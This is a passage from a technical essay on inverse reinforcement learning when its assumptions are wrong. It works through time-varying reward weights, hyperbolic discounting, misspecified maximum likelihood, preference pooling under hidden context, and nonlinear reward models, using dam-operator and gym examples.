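Qₜ(s,a) = wₜ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Qₜ₊₁(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum is over next actions a′. Qₜ₊₁ uses the weights of time t+1 and, through the same equation, all later weights. If the operator instead plans as if today's weights will last, the equation is

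Qₜ(s,a) = wₜ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Qₜ(s′,a′).

Under the second equation, storing is worth 0 in May, so the operator generates electricity and has nothing stored for the farms in July. If the operator thinks the weight might change, the future value is an average over the possible weights. An even chance that the July weight will be 3 or 0 makes storing worth 1.5, which is still enough for the operator to store. Storage in May is therefore evidence of the weight the operator expects in July, which may differ from the actual July weight.

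Putting the date in the state removes the change from the reward. Solving the problem in the usual way then leads to the first equation, which assumes that the operator foresees the change. This method also requires weights for dates after the records end, because the operator's plans may extend beyond them.

Some methods that let weights change use the second equation. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models an animal's reward as φ(s,a)·w(t), but computes the value of the next state with the weights at time t. Sheng and colleagues fit a separate reward for each of a mouse's aims and solve each one as if that aim would last, so their simulated mouse never plans its trip home while looking for water. This simplification may be reasonable for a mouse, but it is a poor one for an operator who knows when the irrigation season starts.

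Either error distorts the inferred weights. If the operator foresees July and the analyst assumes otherwise, the analyst will infer that the operator's concern for supply begins in May, which is too early. If the operator does not foresee July and the analyst assumes foresight, the analyst will infer from the use of water for electricity in May that the July weight on supply is below 1. When July comes, the operator may give up two units of electricity for one unit of supply, which under the model can only be a mistake.

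### Constant rewards and reversed plans

People can abandon a plan even when their rewards are constant and they have learned nothing new. Economists call discounting by γᵗ exponential. Behavioural research suggests that the way people and animals discount is closer to hyperbolic, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. With k = 1, a reward loses half its value when it moves from now to the next step, but only about 1% when it moves from step 100 to step 101.

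Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequence with a gym membership. Buying the membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits are three successive steps with rewards of −1, −16 and 30, while going home is always worth 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person prefers it to going home. Once they have bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they now prefer to go home.

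With exponential discounting and constant rewards, anyone who found buying worthwhile would go on to exercise. To explain the reversal without noise, an analyst who assumes γ = 0.9 and holds the other rewards fixed must conclude that the reward for exercise fell from above about −25.9 at the start to below −27 one step later. The true reward was −16 throughout.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to respond to such reversals. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the reversal and never buys it. With exponential discounting, all three people behave the same way.

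Even the resolute person can appear to have changing weights. In Skalse and Abate's example, someone chooses between a reward of 2 now and 3 one step later. Someone who starts at that choice takes the 2, because the later reward is worth only 3/2. Someone who planned two steps earlier was comparing 2/3 with 3/4, so they wait for the 3. An observer who records only the present state sees different choices in the same state.

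Discounting multiplies all the rewards on a given day by the same factor, so it can change how an operator trades electricity in May against supply in July, but not how the operator trades flooding against shortage on the same day. If the same-day trade-off changes, discounting cannot be the direct reason. A change only in trade-offs between dates could come from either discounting or changing weights.

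*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) defines three properties of preferences over dated payments. Preferences are time-consistent if the person ranks payments on given dates the same way whenever asked. They are stationary if, at any one moment, delaying two payments by the same amount never changes their ranking. They are time-invariant if the person ranks payments the same way at different times, provided the delays from the moment of choice are the same. Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. A reversed plan therefore shows that preferences are not stationary, have changed over time, or both.

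Changing preferences need not lead to reversals. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone with a particular preference about having wine on day 10. That preference violates stationarity, but it causes no reversal because the person's earlier and later selves agree about day 10. Similarly, the operator who foresees that shortage will matter in July has no reason to abandon the plan made in May.

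In Halevy's main experiment, students chose between $100 immediately and a varying amount a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and a varying amount in five. Four weeks later they faced the second choice again, now with the $100 available immediately. Of 117 students, 61 changed their answer to it. Only 12 of the 61 had time-invariant preferences, as hyperbolic discounting with constant tastes would require. Another 25 had stationary preferences that changed over time, and 24 had preferences that were neither stationary nor time-invariant. If answers $1 apart count as the same, 47 students were inconsistent, of whom 11 were time-invariant and 24 stationary.

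Changing preferences were therefore more common than hyperbolic discounting alone among these students, but their tastes had not necessarily changed. Of the 25 students who took every immediate payment in at least one of the lists offering $100 at once, only 4 were time-invariant. Halevy suggests that some may have been short of cash, so their constraints may have changed instead. Students could also have treated delayed payments differently because they distrusted the experimenter.

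New information is another explanation. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) considers people who choose in advance and again later, after they may have learned something. Suppose the options lie along a line and people like each one less the further it is from their favourite. Strack and Taubinsky prove that the data then rule out time-consistent preferences only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options, which is rare.

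Strack and Taubinsky's working paper applies this reasoning to a well-known snack experiment, in which about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance but only about 20% did on the day. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of having overeaten on the day. If they have, the healthy snack is better for them by 5 units. If they haven't, the unhealthy one is better by 1 unit. A week in advance, the healthy snack is better by an expected 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, yet on the day the person will choose the unhealthy one 80% of the time. The reward is constant once the state includes how full the person is.

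This ambiguity can make estimates of impatience almost meaningless. Strack and Taubinsky also consider made-up data on people who plan to do half of a task at one time and half later, but do only 45% on average when the first time comes. They estimate the weight on future effort relative to present effort, which is 1 for someone with no bias towards the present. The same data give estimates from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on how the cost of effort rises and what people learn between the two decisions. Strack and Taubinsky find that the bias can be identified if people can also trade the options against something whose value to them does not change between the decisions, such as money in the distant future.

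Models of longer sequences of choices have a similar problem. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) study sophisticated decision-makers who are biased towards the present, and assume that some differences in circumstances do not change the current reward. These assumptions usually identify the discount factors, but precise estimates are hard to obtain because the assumptions do not make good use of preference reversals.

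### What behaviour reveals when discounting is not exponential

Skalse and Abate ask what an analyst could learn with unlimited data and full knowledge of the discount function, the noise level and the way actions affect future states. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. The limit on steps matters because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so hyperbolic discounting can give infinite values in a problem that never ends. The limit also prevents any state from recurring within an episode, so to apply the results to a year at the dam, the analyst would have to include the date in the state.

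They add Boltzmann noise to the resolute, naive and sophisticated models. For naive and sophisticated decision-makers, they prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when their Q values differ by an amount that depends only on the state. This condition generalises potential shaping, but the added terms have no simple formula. They leave the resolute case open because a resolute policy may depend on time.

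Another theorem shows that a reward inferred under one discount function can give the wrong behaviour under another. Suppose actions affect the probability of reaching at least one later state, and the two discount functions treat a one-step delay differently. Then for any true reward, some other reward produces exactly the same observed behaviour but different behaviour under the new discounting. The theorem covers all three models and also applies to a change from one exponential rate to another, so the problem is not unique to hyperbolic discounting.

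The gym can illustrate this with two naive people who both discount hyperbolically with k = 1:

| | Values the benefits | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Q of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Q of exercising, after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan if γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

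Going home is worth 0 to both. With σ = 1, each buys a membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time, so we cannot tell them apart however much data we have on these choices. If they discounted exponentially at γ = 0.9, the first would exercise and the second would not. Someone who wants to help each person follow the plan they would make if they were more patient cannot tell from their behaviour what that plan is.

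Skalse and Abate allow the reward to take any form, so the theorem does not show that every restricted model has this problem. Suppose the analyst knows that buying a membership has a reward of −1 and going home a reward of 0. The choice probabilities then imply that exercise is worth −16 and the benefits 30, and the second person's reward is no longer possible. But this inference depends on knowing the reward for buying. An analyst who wrongly assumes that having a membership brings no pleasure will conclude that the second person values exercise for its benefits.

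## What the estimates converge to when the assumptions are false

An analyst who assumes the wrong kind of reward still gets an estimate, and more data make it more precise but not correct. The estimate converges to a particular set of weights, which depends on the decision-maker's real preferences and on the situations in which their choices were recorded.

### The closest model in the wrong class

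White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what happens to maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, when no parameters make the model true. Under technical conditions, the estimate converges to the parameters that bring the model closest to the truth. White credits Berk and Huber with earlier versions of this result. Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a decision-maker takes the first of two options with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

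D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probability of a choice, p, and the model's probability, q, is zero when q equals p. It grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1 while p stays in between, so the fit avoids weights that make the model nearly certain of a choice that sometimes goes the other way.

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation. With enough data, the average log-probability that a model with weights w assigns to the observations approaches its expected value under the true distribution g, and

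E[log f_w(X)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f_w).

The first term on the right does not contain w, so the weights that maximise the likelihood also minimise the divergence, which makes them the best fit possible within the false model. The notes assume independent observations, but each day's release from a dam affects the next day's choice. White extended the theory to dependent data in a later book, as Cosma Shalizi explains in a review.

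### Fitted weights reproduce averages

Under the Boltzmann choice model with a linear reward, the observed features minus the predicted ones average zero at the best-fitting weights. For choices between an option with features x and a fixed alternative worth 0, this means

E[x · (p(x) − q_w(x))] = 0,

where p(x) is the real probability of choosing the option, q_w(x) is the model's, and the average runs over the situations in the data. The model therefore reproduces the average features of the chosen options, whatever produced those averages. If two operators face the same situations and their choices have the same average flooding and shortage, they get the same weights, even if one has a linear reward and the other follows a rule of thumb.

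The same holds for sequences of choices. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) chooses weights for which the predicted and observed feature totals agree, apart from directions that the behaviour cannot identify.

When the model is wrong, the best-fitting weights also depend on which choices the data contain, so a different mix of pairs can lead to different weights for the same person. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Boltzmann model to pairs minimises the average divergence, with each pair counted as often as it appears. If the model is correct, the mix affects only how fast the estimate converges.

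### Four small examples

In each example below, a dam operator accepts or rejects a series of proposals, and rejecting one is worth 0. The recorded feature x₁ is 1 in half the proposals and −1 in the other half. The noise level σ is 1, the operator's choices follow the Boltzmann model, and the analyst has unlimited data.

Suppose x₁ is electricity, relative to the usual plan, and the true utility is x₁ − 2x₂, where x₂ is harm to fish. Nobody records x₂, and in the data it always equals x₁. The utility is then x₁ − 2x₁ = −x₁, so the analyst recovers a weight of −1 instead of 1 and concludes that the operator dislikes electricity. The model predicts every choice frequency correctly until someone installs a fish ladder that removes the harm. The operator will then accept 73% of the proposals for more electricity, while the model predicts 27%. This is omitted-feature bias, and its size depends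 on how much x₂ changes with x₁. If the harm were always half of x₁, the fitted weight would be 0.

(b) Now suppose the omitted feature is independent of x₁. The true weight on x₁ is 1, and an unrecorded request from the town adds 3 or −3 to the proposal's utility with equal chance. Leaving out the request biases the estimated weight on x₁, although leaving out an independent feature would not bias the other coefficients in ordinary linear regression. When x₁ = 1, the operator accepts with probability 98% if the request adds 3 and 12% if it adds −3, which averages to 55%. A Boltzmann model without the request reproduces that frequency with a weight of only log(0.551/0.449) = 0.20.

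The weights can shrink by different proportions, so even a regulator who needs only their ratios can be misled. Suppose there is a second recorded feature x₂, also 1 or −1 and independent of x₁, with a true weight of 2. The fitted weights are 0.44 for x₁ and 0.65 for x₂, a ratio of 1.46 instead of 2.

Suppose the true reward is the product x₁x₂, where x₁ is extra stored water and x₂ is 1 in a dry year and −1 in a wet one, so storage is valuable in dry years and dangerous in wet ones. The analyst records both features but assumes a linear reward. The fitted weight on storage is 0.57 if 80% of the data come from dry years, −0.57 if 80% come from wet years, and 0 if the data are evenly split. The weight on x₂ is 0 in all three cases. With evenly split data, both features therefore appear irrelevant, even though together they fully determine the reward.

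(d) Suppose the weight on x₁ is 3 in the first half of the records and 0 in the second. When x₁ = 1, the operator accepts 95% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, so the pooled frequency is 72.6%. The corresponding weight is log(0.726/0.274) = 0.98, well below the mean of 1.5, because probabilities level off near 100%. Raising a weight from 1.5 to 3 adds 13 percentage points to the acceptance rate, while lowering it to 0 takes away 32.

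The fitted weights in (b) and (d) depend on how much the proposals differ from the alternative. If x₁ is plus or minus some other amount, they are:

| Size of x₁ | (b) Omitted request, true weight 1 | (d) Weight of 3 or 0, mean 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Large differences in x₁ outweigh the town's request, so the estimate in (b) approaches the true weight. In (d), the operator ignores x₁ half the time, however large it is, so a large x₁ makes the pooled weight small.

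Checking the fit on the original data would not reveal these errors, because the one-weight models in (a), (b) and (d) all reproduce the observed frequencies exactly when x₁ is 1 or −1. More varied proposals would expose the error in (d). At x₁ = 3, the pooled model predicts that the operator will accept 95% of the time, but the true rate is 75%.

### When earlier choices affect later ones

In a sequential problem, the odds of an action reflect both its immediate reward and what it leads to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets out the equations. With σ = 1, the log-odds between actions a and b are

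log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = r(s,a) − r(s,b) + γ[v(s,a) − v(s,b)],

where v is the expected value of the state that follows. Behaviour in one state determines only the sum, so an error in the reward can offset an error in the future value.

Suppose that in May the operator can use a unit of water to generate electricity or store it. The electricity has a true weight of 1. Storing the water keeps the lake attractive to bathers in July, which is worth 2 to the operator, but the analyst has no feature for bathers. Ignoring discounting, the log-odds of storing are 2 − 1 = 1, so the operator stores the water 73% of the time. If electricity is the only feature, the analyst needs to give it a weight of −1 to explain this. The records include every feature of the May decision except its effect on bathers two months later, which is linked to electricity because water used in May can't be stored for July.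 In October, when storing brings no bathers, the operator will generate electricity 73% of the time, but the model will predict 27%.

A linear reward with constant weights limits these offsetting errors. The model calculates future values from the same weights as today's rewards, so changing a weight to fit the choices in July also changes the predicted value of storing water in May. The fitted weights are therefore a compromise between months, and the weight on a correctly measured feature can shift to compensate for a mistake about another feature.

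Earlier choices also determine which later choices the data contain. Suppose the operator's weight on delivering water in July is 3 in half the years and 0 in the rest, and the operator knows in May which it will be. Using the water for electricity in May is worth 1. If the operator stores it instead, they can choose in July whether to deliver it. The operator stores the water in 89% of the years when the July weight is 3 and in 42% of the others. About two thirds of the recorded July choices therefore come from years with the high weight, and the pooled estimate is 1.42, compared with 0.98 in example (d), which has the same mixture of weights.

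### Comparisons pooled over different people

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer, then fit a single reward to everyone's answers. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this model learns when answers depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's answer but is not an input to the model. Hidden context may be who is answering, what they were told to judge, or the date.

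They assume unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a separate score for each response, so the reward can take any form. They prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. Because each response has its own score, matching averages forces the model to reproduce how often each one wins. A response's predicted number of wins rises with its score, so the response that wins more often gets the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review, traces the underlying identity back to Ernst Zermelo's work on paired comparisons.

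A high Borda count need not mean a high average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and could mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose mentioning it is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a nuisance and 10 to the rest. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1.2 on average, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the model learns to leave it out. If the benefit were worth only 2, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right, yet the comparisons would be identical, so no method could distinguish the two cases from this data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm that receives only such comparisons can always rank responses by average utility.

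The fitted ranking can be wrong even if the majority favours the better response in every pair. Suppose 60% of people value responses A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, while the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons while A wins 60%, and the model ranks B first. If the developer leaves C out of the data, the model ranks A first.

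Under a mild condition, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking still agrees with average utility if hidden context acts like ordinary noise, meaning its effects on different responses are independent and have the same distribution. Hidden context does not act this way when groups of people reliably want different things.

They also tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then used the fitted rewards to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward fitted only to the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, one fitted only to the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%, and one fitted to both did so for 25.1%. Their own method learns a range of scores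 for each response instead of one number. One version, which compared responses by the bottom of their ranges, cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, down from 68.2%.

Requiring the reward to be linear can make it contradict a unanimous preference. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that when each response has its own score, the fitted reward favours the same member of a pair as the hidden contexts do whenever they all agree. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that this guarantee fails for linear rewards. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the theorem, Bradley-Terry and a broad class of similar methods can rank one option above another that everyone prefers, even when each person's own preferences are linear.

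Suppose, for example, that 60% of people have utility x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 40% have −x₁ + 0.1x₂, so everyone likes x₂, and that everyone always picks the option they prefer. The data contain equal numbers of three kinds of pair, in which the first option exceeds the second in (x₁, x₂) by (1, 0), (2, 1) or (0, 0.01). The first option is chosen 60% of the time in the first two kinds and always in the third. Under the Boltzmann model, if x₁ has a positive weight, a difference of 2 in x₁ should win more often than a difference of 1. Because the share stays at 60%, the fit offsets the larger difference in x₁ with a negative weight on x₂. The fitted weights are 0.36 on x₁ and −0.30 on x₂, even though everyone likes x₂. The unanimous pairs hardly affect the fit because their options differ by only 0.01.

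Researchers have proposed changing the fitting method or the data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the likelihood with a linear programme that includes every unanimous preference as a constraint. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mixture of preferences in a population, and that people need to rank at least three responses. Asking the same person the same question several times can help. In example (d), separate frequencies of 95% and 50% give weights of 3 and 0, which average 1.5, while the pooled frequency gives 0.98. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions per person and task are needed to recover the ranking by average utility.

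### Errors in the link from reward to behaviour

An analyst can also be wrong about how behaviour follows from reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent the analyst's assumption as a function f that turns a reward into a policy, and the real process as another function g. A decision-maker with reward R* follows the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). For f to be robust to g, every such R̂ must be equivalent to R*. The model f must also be able to produce every policy that g can, and must identify the reward up to equivalence when it is the correct model.

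How robust each model is depends on how closely R̂ must match R*. If R̂ only needs to have the same best policies as R*, the Boltzmann model is robust to any process that takes every action with some positive probability and the best actions with the highest probability. If R̂ must rank all policies in the same order as R*, as a regulator comparing new proposals would need, the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are robust only to a wrong noise level. The assumption that people always act optimally is not robust to any error by either standard.

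None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong probabilities for the next state. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a similar ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2023 that it would lead to one. The paper measures the distance between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite, so rewards about 0.5 apart are almost unrelated. It proves that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least about 0.5 from the true one, as long as actions affect what happens next.

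Potential shaping explains why. Suppose an operator discounts at 0.99 per day, and we add 990 to the reward for filling the lake today and subtract 1,000 from the reward for emptying it tomorrow. The subtracted 1,000 is worth 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 today, so the two changes cancel and the operator behaves as before. At a discount factor of 0.98, it is worth only 980, which leaves a difference of 10 that may be enough to change the best plan. Larger changes leave a larger difference. An analyst who assumes 0.98 sees the same behaviour with or without the changes and must infer the same reward, although the two true rewards can rank policies very differently at 0.98.

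Wrong beliefs about the environment have a similar effect. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid and often slides diagonally. Two rewards based on the direction of each movement have the same expected value for every action there, so they produce identical behaviour. If the ground were not slippery, one would reward moving right and the other moving left.

In a third theorem, Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward, however small the error in the observed policy. For example, the operator chooses an option 50.25% of the time if its weight is 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if its weight is −0.01, so opposite preferences produce choice rates only half a percentage point apart. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because shaping terms can make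 a reward large without affecting behaviour.

These are worst-case results, so a single extreme reward is enough to rule out a guarantee. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. Villin and colleagues assume a linear reward with known features and bounded weights. They find that if the decision-maker acts suboptimally, the extra loss from using the inferred reward is proportional to the decision-maker's own shortfall. They measure how well the resulting policy performs, which is a less demanding test than ranking every policy correctly.

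### How far the theorems apply to a wrong reward class

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the link from reward to behaviour. The analyst can restrict them to linear rewards, but only by assuming that the true reward is linear in the same features. The positive results then still hold, but the negative results may not, because the restriction can exclude the extreme rewards used in the proofs, such as a large bonus for filling the lake. The restricted theorems do not cover an operator who really does value a full lake, and the analyst is back in the position of example (a).

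The theorems also assume that the inferred reward reproduces the observed policy exactly. A linear reward with a few weights usually cannot do this, so White's result describes what the estimate converges to. The size of the error then depends on the missing features and the mix of situations, and Skalse and Abate's distances do not measure either.

Their reassuring result for the Boltzmann model also fails when the reward class is wrong. In the balanced version of example (c), the operator chooses the better option most often in every situation, but the linear fit gives both features a weight of 0 and so rates the options equally. The warning about small errors still applies. If a feature has a true weight of 0.01, and an omitted feature that always has the same value has a weight of −0.02, the analyst recovers −0.01 for the first feature. Leaving out the second feature changes the predicted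 choices by half a percentage point and reverses the inferred preference.

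## Rewards that are not linear in the given features

If a dam operator likes stored water in dry years and dislikes it in wet ones, a linear reward can make both storage and dryness seem irrelevant. Adding the product of the two features would fix this, but the analyst would have to think of it first. Non-linear methods search the records for such combinations.

Most of these methods calculate the likelihood in the same way. The analyst starts with a trial function g that turns the features f of each state into a reward, r(s) = g(f(s)). With the noise level σ set to 1, the value of each action follows from

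Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The log-likelihood is the total of Q(s,a) − V(s) over all recorded decisions, and the analyst adjusts g to increase it. A linear reward is the case g(f) = w·f. The more shapes g can take, the more closely it can fit the records, including the operator's accidental slips, so a flexible method also needs something to restrain it.

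### Combining features with "and"

The most limited non-linear methods join yes-or-no features with "and". For example, "storage is high and the year is dry" becomes a new feature with its own weight. The reward is linear in these conjunctions, so fitting the weights is no harder, but the method also has to choose the conjunctions. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) describes a 2013 method by Choi and Kim that learns the conjunctions and their weights together. The method is Bayesian and constrains the fit with a prior distribution over possible conjunctions. The resulting reward is piecewise constant, so it can change only in jumps, when a feature switches between yes and no. It may also need many conjunctions, because nine yes-or-no features have 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

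An earlier method of this kind, published by Levine, Popović and Koltun in 2010, assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally, so the reward had to explain every mistake. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), they tested the method on imperfect demonstrations. The method produced an overly complicated reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes would have been the best actions.

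### Gaussian processes step by step

Levine, Popović and Koltun's 2011 method allows for mistakes in the observed behaviour and lets the reward vary smoothly and nonlinearly with the features. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Ordinary Gaussian-process regression needs examples of the output, but nobody observes the rewards, so the method infers them from actions.

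First, the analyst chooses a set of reference points, called inducing points, in the space of feature values. Levine and colleagues used every state in the demonstrations plus some random ones. The list of unknown rewards at these points is u.

Next, a kernel sets how closely the rewards at two points x and x′ should agree:

k(x,x′) = c · exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

The number c sets the overall variance of the reward, and each λᵢ sets the relevance of one feature. If λᵢ is zero, two states that differ only in feature i must have the same reward. If λᵢ is large, even a small difference in that feature allows the rewards to differ.

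The rewards at all other states then follow from

r(x) = k(x,X) K⁻¹ u,

where k(x,X) lists the kernel values between x and the inducing points, and K holds the kernel values among the inducing points themselves. This is the mean of the Gaussian process given u. Levine and colleagues ignore the remaining uncertainty around the mean, which spares them an integral that has no exact solution.

Finally, an optimiser adjusts u, c and the relevances together to maximise

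log P(actions | r) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(c,λ).

The first term is the log-likelihood from the planning equations. The second penalises rewards that differ sharply between similar points, and the third favours simple kernels. With these three terms alone, a reward that is zero everywhere scores best, because the third term grows without limit as the rewards in u and either c or all the relevances shrink to zero. The last term, a prior on c and λ, prevents this and also pushes the relevance of unneeded features towards zero. The score can have several local peaks, so Levine and colleagues restart the search from random points when necessary. Each step inverts K, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points.

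A side effect of this restraint is that the predicted reward returns to the Gaussian process's prior mean of zero far from every inducing point. Suppose shortage is the only feature, with c = 1 and λ = 0.01, and the only two inducing points are no shortage, with a fitted reward of 0, and a shortage of 20, with a fitted reward of −4. The predicted reward for a shortage of 10 is about −2.1, close to the −2 on a straight line. For a shortage of 60, the straight line gives −12 but the Gaussian process gives almost 0, which implies that the worst drought does almost no harm. Levine and colleagues suggest that a cautious planner could avoid regions where the process is uncertain, but their method uses only the mean.

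### The object world and the highway

Levine and colleagues used two simulated tasks to compare their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes a linear reward. They scored each learned reward by finding the best policy under it and measuring how much less true reward that policy earned than the best possible policy. They did this in the environment used for fitting and in four new environments with the same rules.

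The first task, the object world, is a grid of 32 by 32 cells with coloured objects scattered over it. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. A cell has a positive reward if it is within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of an object with outer colour 2. If it is near only outer colour 1, the reward is negative, and everywhere else it is zero. The basic version has two possible colours and therefore four distances, one to the nearest object with each inner colour and one to the nearest object with each outer colour. The two distances for inner colours don't affect the reward. The demonstrator chose actions with Boltzmann noise, and each action had a 30% chance of moving in a random direction instead.

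In one version of the test, the features were 128 yes-or-no answers, such as whether an object of a given colour was within three cells. A linear reward on these features can represent any curve in each distance separately, so the only thing it cannot represent is the interaction between colours. Suppose the true reward is 1 near both colours, −1 near colour 1 alone, and 0 near colour 2 alone. To match the last two values, being near colour 1 must contribute −1 and being near colour 2 must contribute 0, so the linear reward near both is −1 instead of 1.

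With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian-process rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward. This was still true when Levine and colleagues raised the number of colours to 12, so that only two of the 24 distances were relevant. The linear rewards improved with more data but stayed worse. They did worse still when the features were the raw distances, because a linear reward then cannot represent the thresholds either.

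The second task was to drive on a three-lane highway as fast as possible, without exceeding twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The penalty for speed therefore depends on where the police are. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than the linear method on the highway used for fitting, but much better on new highways. The linear method had fitted a combination of features that happened to produce good driving on one road, so testing it only on that road would have revealed little wrong.

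The Gaussian process also did better when people gave the demonstrations, and its results were about as good as with simulated ones. But these people were trying to follow the rule about police vehicles, so the test did not measure their own preferences. Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that would be hard for linear methods, and that they expect the linear method to do about as well as the Gaussian process if the analyst already has the right features.

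### Neural networks

Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, which turns features into a reward through several layers of simple calculations. The network's weights θ have no individual meaning, but the gradient used to fit them closely resembles the linear one:

∇L(θ) = Σ [observed visits to s − predicted visits to s] · ∂g(f(s))/∂θ,

where the sum runs over states. If the demonstrator visits a state more often than the model predicts, the gradient raises that state's reward, and the network's structure determines which other rewards rise with it. For a linear reward, ∂g/∂w is just f(s), so the formula reduces to observed minus predicted feature counts. A penalty on large weights, called weight decay, restrains the fit. Unlike linear feature matching, the problem is not convex, so different starting weights can lead to different rewards.

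On the object world, the network with two hidden layers needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do equally well, and it overfitted slightly more when there were many irrelevant colours. Wulfmeier and colleagues then designed the binary world, a task that suits a network better. Each cell is red or blue, and its nine features are the colours in the three-by-three block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

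The network recovered this reward accurately from 128 demonstrations. The Gaussian process did worse because its kernel assumes that similar patterns have similar rewards, whereas here changing one cell from red to blue can turn a positive reward into a negative one. The method based on conjunctions also did badly, since it would need all 512 combinations to represent the reward in full. A linear reward would be exact with two more features, one for a count of four and one for a count of five, so the network's advantage is that nobody has to supply those features.

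A network can learn features from raw input. Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer network only the objects in each cell, without any distances. As the number of demonstrations grew, the network approached the earlier accuracy, but it could not exceed it because the researchers had calculated the true reward from the original features.

These experiments compare methods on rewards that are non-linear by design, so they cannot show how often people's preferences are non-linear. Three later studies with human participants keep the reward linear and test for faults in its features or in the data about those features.

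### When the feature is missing

More flexibility in g does not help if the input lacks what the person cares about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot arm a way to estimate whether its features can explain what a person does. The robot models a movement's probability as proportional to exp(−β θ·Φ), where Φ holds the movement's feature totals and θ holds their weights as penalties. Most methods fix β, the inverse of the noise level, in advance, but this robot infers it together with θ. If no weights explain the person's movement well, the inferred β is low.

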